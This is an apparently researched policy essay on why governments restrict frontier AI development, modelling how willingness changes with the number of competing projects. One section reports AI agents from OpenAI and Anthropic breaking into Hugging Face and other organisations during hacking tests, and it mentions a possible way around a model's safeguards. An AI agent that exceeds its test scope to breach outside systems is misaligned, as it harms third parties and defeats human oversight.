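The government relaxed its chip restrictions that summer by allowing H20 sales again. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the administration also agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped.

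Officials tightened the controls again in November 2026, after a scandal over Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. A new rule addressed a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, and a week later the department put seven South-East Asian companies on its trade blacklist. The number of Chinese AI projects is a poor explanation for these reversals, because there is no sign that it fell in 2025 and rose again in 2026.

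### Three states regulate while Congress waits

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest and most expensive AI models to be able to shut them down. In his veto message, he counted 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies in California. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, made by a few developers, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

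A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York passed its RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois will require independent audits from January 2027. New York's legislature had approved fines ten times as high as the final ones, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated them down. She presented the law as building on California's while the federal government lagged behind.

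These states acted even though each could have waited for the others, as in the volunteer's dilemma. One state's law may even have encouraged the next, perhaps because copying an existing law adds little burden for developers that already comply with it elsewhere.

As states have become more willing to restrict AI companies, the federal government has tried to limit their power to do so. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. Trump signed an order on state AI laws that December. According to Lautier in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*, it instructed the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court and asked his adviser David Sacks to draft a single federal law to replace them.

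### Brussels, London and Beijing

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, published in 2021, had no specific rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament added some after the release of ChatGPT. In November 2023, near the end of the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties on such models with codes of conduct. By then France had a promising developer of its own, Mistral. President Emmanuel Macron warned that if Europe regulated faster and harder than its competitors, it would end up regulating things it no longer produced.

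The EU kept the binding duties, which took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are so new that there is little evidence yet of how willing the Commission is to use them against a large American company.

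The EU postponed another part of the Act in the same summer. Companies that use AI for high-risk purposes, such as sorting job applications, were due to face new duties from August 2026. Most of those duties will now begin in December 2027, and the ones for AI built into products will begin in August 2028. The Commission had argued that the necessary technical standards were not ready, and presented the delay as part of a wider effort to make European business more competitive.

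Europe gave companies that use AI for high-risk purposes more time to comply but kept the timetable for frontier developers, a much smaller group. The missing standards are enough to explain the delay, and restricting frontier developers does less damage to European industry because most of them are foreign. The size of the two groups may also have mattered, since a regulator with limited enforcement capacity might give the larger one more time.

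Britain has even less of its own industry to protect, if DeepMind counts as American, but it has not imposed binding rules on frontier developers. In October 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, warned that terrorists could use AI to spread fear and destruction, then said Britain would not rush to regulate it. His government set up an institute to test models if their developers agreed.

The Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the "handful of companies" building the most powerful models. The small number of developers was part of the appeal, since it implied that the rules would leave most businesses alone. No bill followed, and the Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed it to align with the Trump administration. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights was still calling for an AI bill.

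China adopted binding rules early. Its draft regulations of April 2023 would have required companies to guarantee the accuracy of their training data. The final version, three months later, required companies only to take effective measures to improve it and exempted systems that they do not offer to the public. Regulators eased the rules while dozens of Chinese companies were rushing to produce rivals to ChatGPT. That fits the idea that competition makes governments less willing to restrict AI, though the final rules are still stricter than anything the US government requires.

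The Chinese rules mainly govern what a chatbot may say, including about politics, so they are only partly comparable with laws against catastrophic accidents. But Chinese leaders also talk about the risk of losing control of AI. In January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that a driver needs working brakes before pressing the accelerator. In November 2026, Xi Jinping told Trump that their countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

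### The reasons officials give

Trump's main argument against strict rules is that China would benefit. "If we don't have it, China's going to have it," he told CBS in November 2026, as quoted in the Financial Express article *'China has no guardrails'*. He added he did not mind guardrails but refused to put the United States in "a deep second position".

Trump appears to count only one rival. In the same interview, Lautier reports, he said the race was between the United States and China, with nobody else in it. A president who believes this would not become more reluctant to restrict American developers if a French or Saudi company reached the frontier, and he might not notice a fourth or fifth Chinese company. Competitive pressure could then be strong without depending on the number of projects.

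Trump also said that America was ahead. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a lead should make restraint easier, but the leader pauses alone only if it takes the danger seriously. When the interviewer said that some industry leaders put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10%, Trump replied that the risk was not as real as people say and could be managed. His low estimate of the danger might be enough to explain his reluctance, whatever China does.

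Fear of a rival can also lead officials to propose new AI projects. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended building artificial general intelligence through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

The spread of dangerous systems does not always persuade officials to restrict developers at home. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese AI models were already being used in cyberattacks. He concluded that the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their technological lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Others could see the same attacks as a reason for every country to slow down.

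American politicians who want to restrict AI mostly cite its power and how hard it may be to control. Senator Bernie Sanders, who has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, called it "insane to continue building a rapidly expanding technology" that many experts say people cannot control (AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026)). Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and "rein in frontier AI labs". Neither gives the number of laboratories as the reason.

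Public statements are imperfect evidence of motives, because politicians choose arguments they expect to be popular. "China will overtake us" may persuade voters who don't care about a chip company's interests. Still, if the number of developers worried officials a lot, they would probably mention it more often.

### AI agents that broke into other systems

The incidents of 2026 help show what prompts a government to act, because they involved more than one company within a few months. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The evaluation organisation METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, followed by a fourth incident in September. According to Veja's *O pedido de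 Xi Jinping aos EUA*, OpenAI's agents also entered an Australian government portal and several US government sites, and similar reports about other laboratories followed.

In September, more than a month after Anthropic first disclosed break-ins, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face. If officials had been responding to the number of companies, they might have opened a broad inquiry once a second company reported break-ins. Hawley's focus on the largest and best-known incident could reflect its severity. It could also reflect publicity, since Hugging Face had announced the attack itself before OpenAI said its agents were probably responsible.

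The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has a broader inquiry that covers OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories. An official confirmed the inquiry on 30 September, but Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, so the number of companies involved in the summer's break-ins cannot have prompted it.

The severity of incidents does not fully explain government restrictions either. The strongest federal measure of the year, the order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, came in June, before any of these break-ins were public. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

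| Event | Developer | Known harm | Known federal response aimed at that developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible way around a model's safeguards, June | Anthropic | None | Order to suspend foreign access |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July | OpenAI | Break-in by about 700 agents | Senate inquiry |
| Breaches during tests, disclosed in July | Anthropic | Break-ins at three organisations | None |

The government was apparently worried that users could bypass the safeguards that stopped Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. The order may have been a response to harm officials feared rather than harm that had occurred. Hundreds of millions of people had access to the model, whereas the break-ins happened during the companies' own tests.

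The government had also quarreled with Anthropic before the order. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and officials responded by adding it to a supply-chain blacklist. The dispute had begun to ease by June. There is no proof that the dispute led to the order, but it is one reason to be careful about treating the order as evidence that the government is generally willing to restrict frontier developers.

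OpenAI said in September that it had paused training of its most capable models while it added safeguards. A government has less need to order a stop when the company has already stopped voluntarily, so the absence of a shutdown order after the attacks is only weak evidence that the government was reluctant to impose one.

### A voluntary accord

In mid-September, the heads of several leading AI developers called for development to slow. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress on legislation, while Trump remained opposed to regulation. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the chance to act before November's midterm elections was essentially gone. Trump called fears about AI a "hoax" in September, but at the end of the month he signed an accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta,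 Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI.

The accord is voluntary. Its signatories promise internal controls, outside auditors and independent board committees to check that they keep their commitments. On 3 December, officials and companies set deadlines for these steps, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and have minimum standards for its internal controls by the end of January 2027. The companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body (TNOnline's *gigantes de IA definem prazos para implementar acordo de segurança* (2026)).

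All four American developers that scored 150 or more on Epoch AI's index in June signed the accord. A president can negotiate with six chief executives much more easily than with thirty, and the companies can see whether their main competitors have signed. An agreement among many more developers would reassure each signatory less. The small number of leading American companies may therefore have made a voluntary agreement more attractive than a law. If so, a moderate number of projects would have led to milder restrictions, even if officials were quite worried.

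In October Trump created a task force on "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its stated purpose is to coordinate the government's efforts so that America keeps leading the world in AI, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The task force now also discusses the accord's safety deadlines with the companies, so officials responsible for keeping America ahead are also supervising the country's main AI safety agreement.

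### Talks with China

Trump and Xi agreed at a September summit to set up a channel for urgent warnings about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that a new bilateral dialogue would meet by November. But within a week of the summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

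Bessent set out more modest aims on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These measures would not stop or slow a project, but they could help with a later agreement, since states need some way to compare tests and report accidents before they can trust each other to pause.

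When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed, according to Bessent, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks includes this promise, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. During the same visit, Trump said that America opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

The two governments have found it easier to agree on warnings than on limits, because a government gives up little by sending a warning but could lose its lead by accepting a limit. Their two-member dialogue also avoids much of the bargaining and mutual inspection that a larger group would need. Its progress so far does not show whether five or ten states could agree on even this much.

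### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice.

Many of those voters may have been thinking about electricity prices. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that about 33 local measures to restrict data centres passed, and that their supporters were mainly concerned about utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. In a September poll about AI itself, 64% of Americans said it was developing too fast. That suggests broader support for restriction, but it does not show what restrictions people would accept if China continued developing AI.

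The most severe proposal before Congress comes from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would pause the development of systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process was working, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. By mid-2025, seven American developers had passed that threshold, while two had passed the 10^26 threshold used in state laws. The sponsors are thus willing to pause such development at several times as many companies as the states regulate, even though a pause on that scale would be much more disruptive.

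Other bills would allow development to continue. Lau and colleagues describe a revised version of the FRONTIER Act that would require more incident reports, along with audits when developers use AI to build new models with little human involvement. It would override only weaker state laws. Some members of both parties also want companies to keep a "kill switch" that can stop their systems.

A Democratic majority does not guarantee that any of these bills will become law. If Trump vetoed one, overriding him would take two thirds of each house, or about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate if every Democrat voted in favour. Trump has said he would work with Democrats on safeguards. That may be less of a change than it seems, since *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (Duster, 2026) had already described him as open to some guardrails in September.

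The political prospects for restricting AI development improved considerably between September and December, although the number of leading American developers can hardly have changed. An election and a series of incidents took place during those months, and each seems to have mattered more than the number of projects over such a short period.

### Four governments and too many explanations

The governments in the table appear to follow the rising-then-falling curve, but chance alone would produce this pattern one time in six, since two strict and two lenient governments can be ordered in six ways. Britain, with no frontier developers in mid-2025, had no binding rules for them. The EU, with one, and China, with three, had general rules. The US, with seven, had no general federal rules.

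The pattern also depends on how developers and governments are counted. By the capability measure of June 2026, the EU and Britain both have zero domestic developers, so that number cannot explain why only one of them has binding rules. California has many developers and a binding law, so if it counts as a government, there is little evidence that having many developers makes governments less willing to restrict them.

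The gap between agreeing a law and enforcing it also makes the evidence harder to interpret. EU negotiators agreed the AI Act in December 2023, when very few developers had trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers more than two and a half years later. Those powers are better evidence of Europe's willingness to restrict a small field in 2023 than a crowded one in 2026. The recent delay reflects a later decision, but it concerns different companies and different risks.

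Several other things changed as developers multiplied. AI became much more capable, and by 2026 officials had to consider agents that could break into real companies. Elections changed the party in power in Washington and London. Companies also lobbied, and since more companies with more money can lobby harder, some of the effect of lobbying may be due to the number of companies.

Four governments are too few to separate these influences, and they did not decide independently. Britain waited for the United States, New York copied California, and American officials cited China to justify their choices. Even complete records of all four would therefore provide less information than records of four unrelated cases.

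Competitive pressure does not always prevent governments from restricting AI. The EU, China, California and New York all adopted binding rules while important competitors elsewhere were not bound by them. If Anthropic was right that its competitors' systems had the capability that prompted the June order, the existence of similar models does not always prevent restriction either.

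## Why willingness can rise and then fall

Deterrence, limited enforcement and competitive pressure may all affect a government at once. The small model below combines these effects. It is an original illustration with invented inputs, so its results are not estimates for any real government.

Suppose each AI project carries an independent 5% risk of a disaster that would harm everyone, and the government can stop at most five projects. Restriction has downsides, such as lawsuits, lost products and falling behind rivals. Suppose the government would accept up to 12 percentage points of extra disaster risk to avoid them.

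With five projects or fewer, the government can stop all of them and remove a risk of 1 − 0.95^N. With more than five, it removes

0.95^(N − 5) × (1 − 0.95^5)

The first factor is the chance that no remaining project causes a disaster, and the second is the risk from the five projects that the government stops.

| Projects | Risk removed | Does the government act? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 points | No |
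| 3 | 14.3 points | Yes |
| 5 | 22.6 points | Yes |
| 10 | 17.5 points | Yes |
| 20 | 10.5 points | No |
| 40 | 3.8 points | No |

The government acts when there are 3 to 17 projects. With one or two, the danger is too small to justify acting. With 18 or more, a disaster from one of the remaining projects is too likely for acting to be worthwhile. Each project beyond the fifth reduces the benefit of acting by 5%, so the benefit halves with every 13 or 14 additional projects.

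A single government in this model switches abruptly between acting and abstaining, but a group of governments with different costs would change more gradually. If those costs were spread evenly between 0 and 30 points, 17% of governments would act when there is one project, 75% when there are five and 35% when there are twenty. These percentages are close to the invented rising-then-falling curve in the first section.

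### Changing one assumption at a time

Deterring a project removes as much risk as closing it. If each closure persuades another developer to give up, five closures remove ten projects. The benefit then peaks at 40.1 points when there are ten projects, and the government acts if there are between 3 and 33.

Assuming that each closure deters one other project may be too optimistic. Rincke and Traxler (2011), in *Enforcement Spillovers*, studied households that owed television licence fees, using snowfall to separate the effect of inspections from other influences on payment. On average, three detections led one additional household to comply. At that rate, the government in the model would act if there were 3 to 23 projects. AI developers have much more at stake than these households, so their rate could be very different.

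Deterrence could also fail suddenly. In the earlier enforcement example, the agency's threat was too weak to end mass violation by more than 20 developers. If each closure deters one other project when there are 20 or fewer projects, and none when there are more, the benefit drops from 24.0 points with 20 projects to 10.0 with 21, and a clearly willing government would become unwilling.

Competitive pressure narrows the range of project numbers at which the government acts. If the pressure raises the government's loss from acting to 20 points, the government acts only when there are 5 to 7 projects. The table also shows results for a loss that rises with each project and for different levels of risk.

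| Change to the original model | Government acts with |
|---|---|
| None | 3 to 17 projects |
| Each closure deters one more project | 3 to 33 |
| Three closures deter one more project | 3 to 23 |
| Acting costs 20 points | 5 to 7 |
| Cost starts at 12 points and rises by 0.5 per added project | 3 to 10 |
| Each project carries a 20% risk | 1 to 12 |
| Each project carries a 2% risk | Never |
| Half of each project's 5% risk comes from a shared flaw | 4 or 5 |

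When each project is riskier, the government starts intervening with fewer projects but also gives up with fewer. If each has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, even one project justifies intervention, but with 13, closing five would leave eight, which would probably still cause a disaster. If the projects share a flaw, the government intervenes over a narrower range of project numbers, because it can remove the flaw's danger only by stopping every project that has it, and it can't stop six.

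### What makes the curve turn

The fall in willingness depends on both the government's limited capacity and the model's assumption that one disaster is as bad as several. If each additional disaster did as much damage as the first, stopping five projects would prevent the same expected harm, a quarter of one disaster, however many projects there were. The benefit would rise until there were five projects and then stay level, and the government would act whenever there were three or more. Willingness is therefore more likely to fall at high numbers of projects when the danger is something like human extinction, which can happen only once, than when it is separate cyberattacks that each do limited damage.

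Willingness rises steadily if the government can always stop every project, because the risk removed grows with each added project. The government could do this through a moratorium that every developer obeys, or by controlling a chip supply that they all need. But if it can always stop exactly half of the projects, and no more, the benefit still peaks at about 27 projects and falls below 12 points when there are more than 76.

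The government is reluctant to act against one or two projects because acting loses it a fixed number of points, however many projects it stops. If it instead lost 2.4 points for each project stopped, it would act whenever there were between one and seventeen projects, and its willingness would only fall as the number grew.

The net benefit of acting declines steadily only if the cost rises faster than the risk removed. In the original model, the second project adds 4.75 points to the benefit, and later ones add less. If each new project raises the cost by more than 4.75 points, the net benefit falls with every project after the first. For example, suppose acting costs 3 points with one project and 5 more for each additional project. The net benefit is 2.0 points with one project, 1.3 with three and 0.5 with four. With five it is negative, so the government does not act. Foreign projects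 could have this effect if each one made the government much more afraid of falling behind.

Competitive pressure does not have to grow with every entrant, though. In the main version of Gan's race model, the hazard reduction that a laboratory requires before accepting another month's delay always rises with the number of laboratories. When each laboratory adds its own fixed hazard, the requirement is

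3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)Π/(Π + NB)

As before, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is the advantage of arriving a month earlier, Π is the prize and B is what a laboratory is worth without it. With Gan's chosen values, the requirement is 7.5% for two laboratories, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. By the same formula, it would be 5.4% for ten. Each new laboratory is another rival to beat, but it also reduces everyone's chance of winning the prize, and from the fourth laboratory onwards the second effect is stronger. If states behaved the same way, competitive pressure would ease in a crowded field, and governments might remain willing to restrict risky development even with many competing projects. However, Gan's model is about companies and does not test this.

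The combined model also assumes that the remaining projects do not react when the government stops others. Gan finds that their reaction can depend on how many there are. If one laboratory slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too when Π/B is greater than N(N − 2), and speed up when it is smaller. If the prize is worth three times B, for example, a single rival would slow down, two rivals would not react, and three would speed up unless they were already racing as fast as the model allows. Restraining one project slightly could therefore make the others safer in a small field and more dangerous in a larger one.

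If a large restriction makes one of three laboratories almost stop its capability research, however, the other two cut theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction that a rule binding all three would achieve. A model that ignores the rivals' reaction therefore understates the benefit of such a restriction.

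### How a straight line hides the turn

Suppose researchers know exactly what share of the group of governments with costs between 0 and 30 points acts at each number of projects. If they fit a straight line to these data, as the main studies of separatists did, its slope will depend on the largest number of projects in the data.

| Numbers of projects observed | Estimated effect of one more project on the share that acts |
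|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | +4.1 points |
| 1 to 17 | 0.0 points |
| 1 to 30 | −1.3 points |

One team would report that willingness rises with the number of projects, another that there is no relation, and a third that willingness falls, even though all three estimates come from the same curve and contain no measurement error.

The reason is that a fitted line's slope is a weighted average of the slopes along the curve. Kunievsky (2025) explains in *Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World* that the weights are largest near the mean of the data and almost zero at the edges. With one observation at each number from 1 to 17, the four steep upward steps get 17% of the weight and the twelve gentle downward steps get 83%. After weighting, the upward and downward steps cancel almost exactly.

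Adding control variables does not solve the problem and can bias the estimate. Kunievsky shows that the estimate is still a weighted average of slopes if the controls have a linear relation to the variable of interest, but can be biased if they do not. This matters for AI because models became more capable as developers multiplied, and the two may not have grown in proportion. A study that used a linear control for capability could attribute some of capability's effect to the number of projects.

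### Tests for a turning point

Adding the square of the number of projects gives a quadratic curve, which can bend but must be symmetrical around its peak. When fitted to the 17 values in the example, the curve peaks at nine projects instead of five.

Fitting a quadratic regression can also indicate a peak where none exists. *Two-lines* (Simonsohn, 2017) reports simulations in which the true relationship was logarithmic, and so always rising, but the quadratic indicated an inverted U in every sample. The same method can miss a real turn, even with unlimited data.

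Simonsohn (2025), in *Bending Over Backwards*, discusses a study claiming that workers who use generative AI moderately are the most creative. On a seven-point scale of AI use, 38% of the workers scored between 1 and 2, and fewer than 10% scored between 6 and 7. The fitted quadratic followed a steep rise among the light users, then had to bend down among the heavy users because a quadratic cannot level off. When Simonsohn dropped the lightest users, the downturn disappeared. Data on AI projects would probably be similarly unbalanced, since few countries have more than two or three frontier developers. A quadratic could therefore suggest that willingness falls when there are many projects, even if it only levels off.

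Lind and Mehlum (2007), in *With or Without U?*, use a stricter test that requires a significant rise at the low end of the data and a significant fall at the high end. They applied it to data from 29 countries to test whether inequality first rises and then falls as countries get richer. The usual check gave strong support, with both terms of the quadratic almost three times their standard errors. The downward slope at the rich end was only 1.85 times its standard error, just enough to pass the stricter test. Simonsohn objects that the stricter test is still valid only if the true curve is quadratic.

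Simonsohn instead fits one line to the low values and another to the high values. He counts the relation as turning if the two slopes have opposite signs and are both statistically significant. In the example with 17 values, splitting after five projects gives a rise of 14.7 points per project before the split and a fall of 2.8 points per project after it. With real data, researchers don't know where to split, so his procedure chooses a point that makes the weaker slope easier to detect. Yair Heller found that the test could still give a false turn about 20% of the time when the data were noisier on one side, and Simonsohn corrected this by using standard errors that allow for uneven noise.

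Another option is a hinge, which joins two lines of any slope with a smooth curve. *Reanalysis of that Nobel prizewinning study of patents and innovation* (2025) applied it to a well-known claim that innovation is highest at moderate levels of competition, using data on 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. With all the industries pooled, a quadratic gave no clear evidence of a turn. The inverted U was much clearer after the analysis allowed for differences between industries, and the hinge supported it too. The hinge's right-hand slope was negative in all 4,000 simulated fits, though the calculation did not always work well with other settings for the curve.

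Simonsohn warns against forcing the lines to meet, because this can produce false turns. The hinge forces them to meet, so a turn would be more convincing if it appeared in both tests than in only one.

The industry result suggests that comparing governments with one another could hide a rise and fall in willingness that each government shows over time. Tracking each government separately could reveal this pattern, but only if the data extended well beyond the peak. Willingness peaks at five projects in the original model, or at ten if each closure deters one more project. There may not yet be enough fields this crowded to study.

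Researchers could test whether willingness rises and then falls by adapting the Princeton game so that defenders faced 1, 5, 20 or 40 challengers but could fight only five. Players would be randomly assigned to one of these numbers. Each challenger that entered would have the same chance of ruining the defender, so the danger per project would stay constant. If participants behaved like the governments with different costs, 75% would act with five challengers and 35% with twenty. About 20 defenders in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting that fall. If the fall were only from 55% to 45%, each group would need nearly 400.
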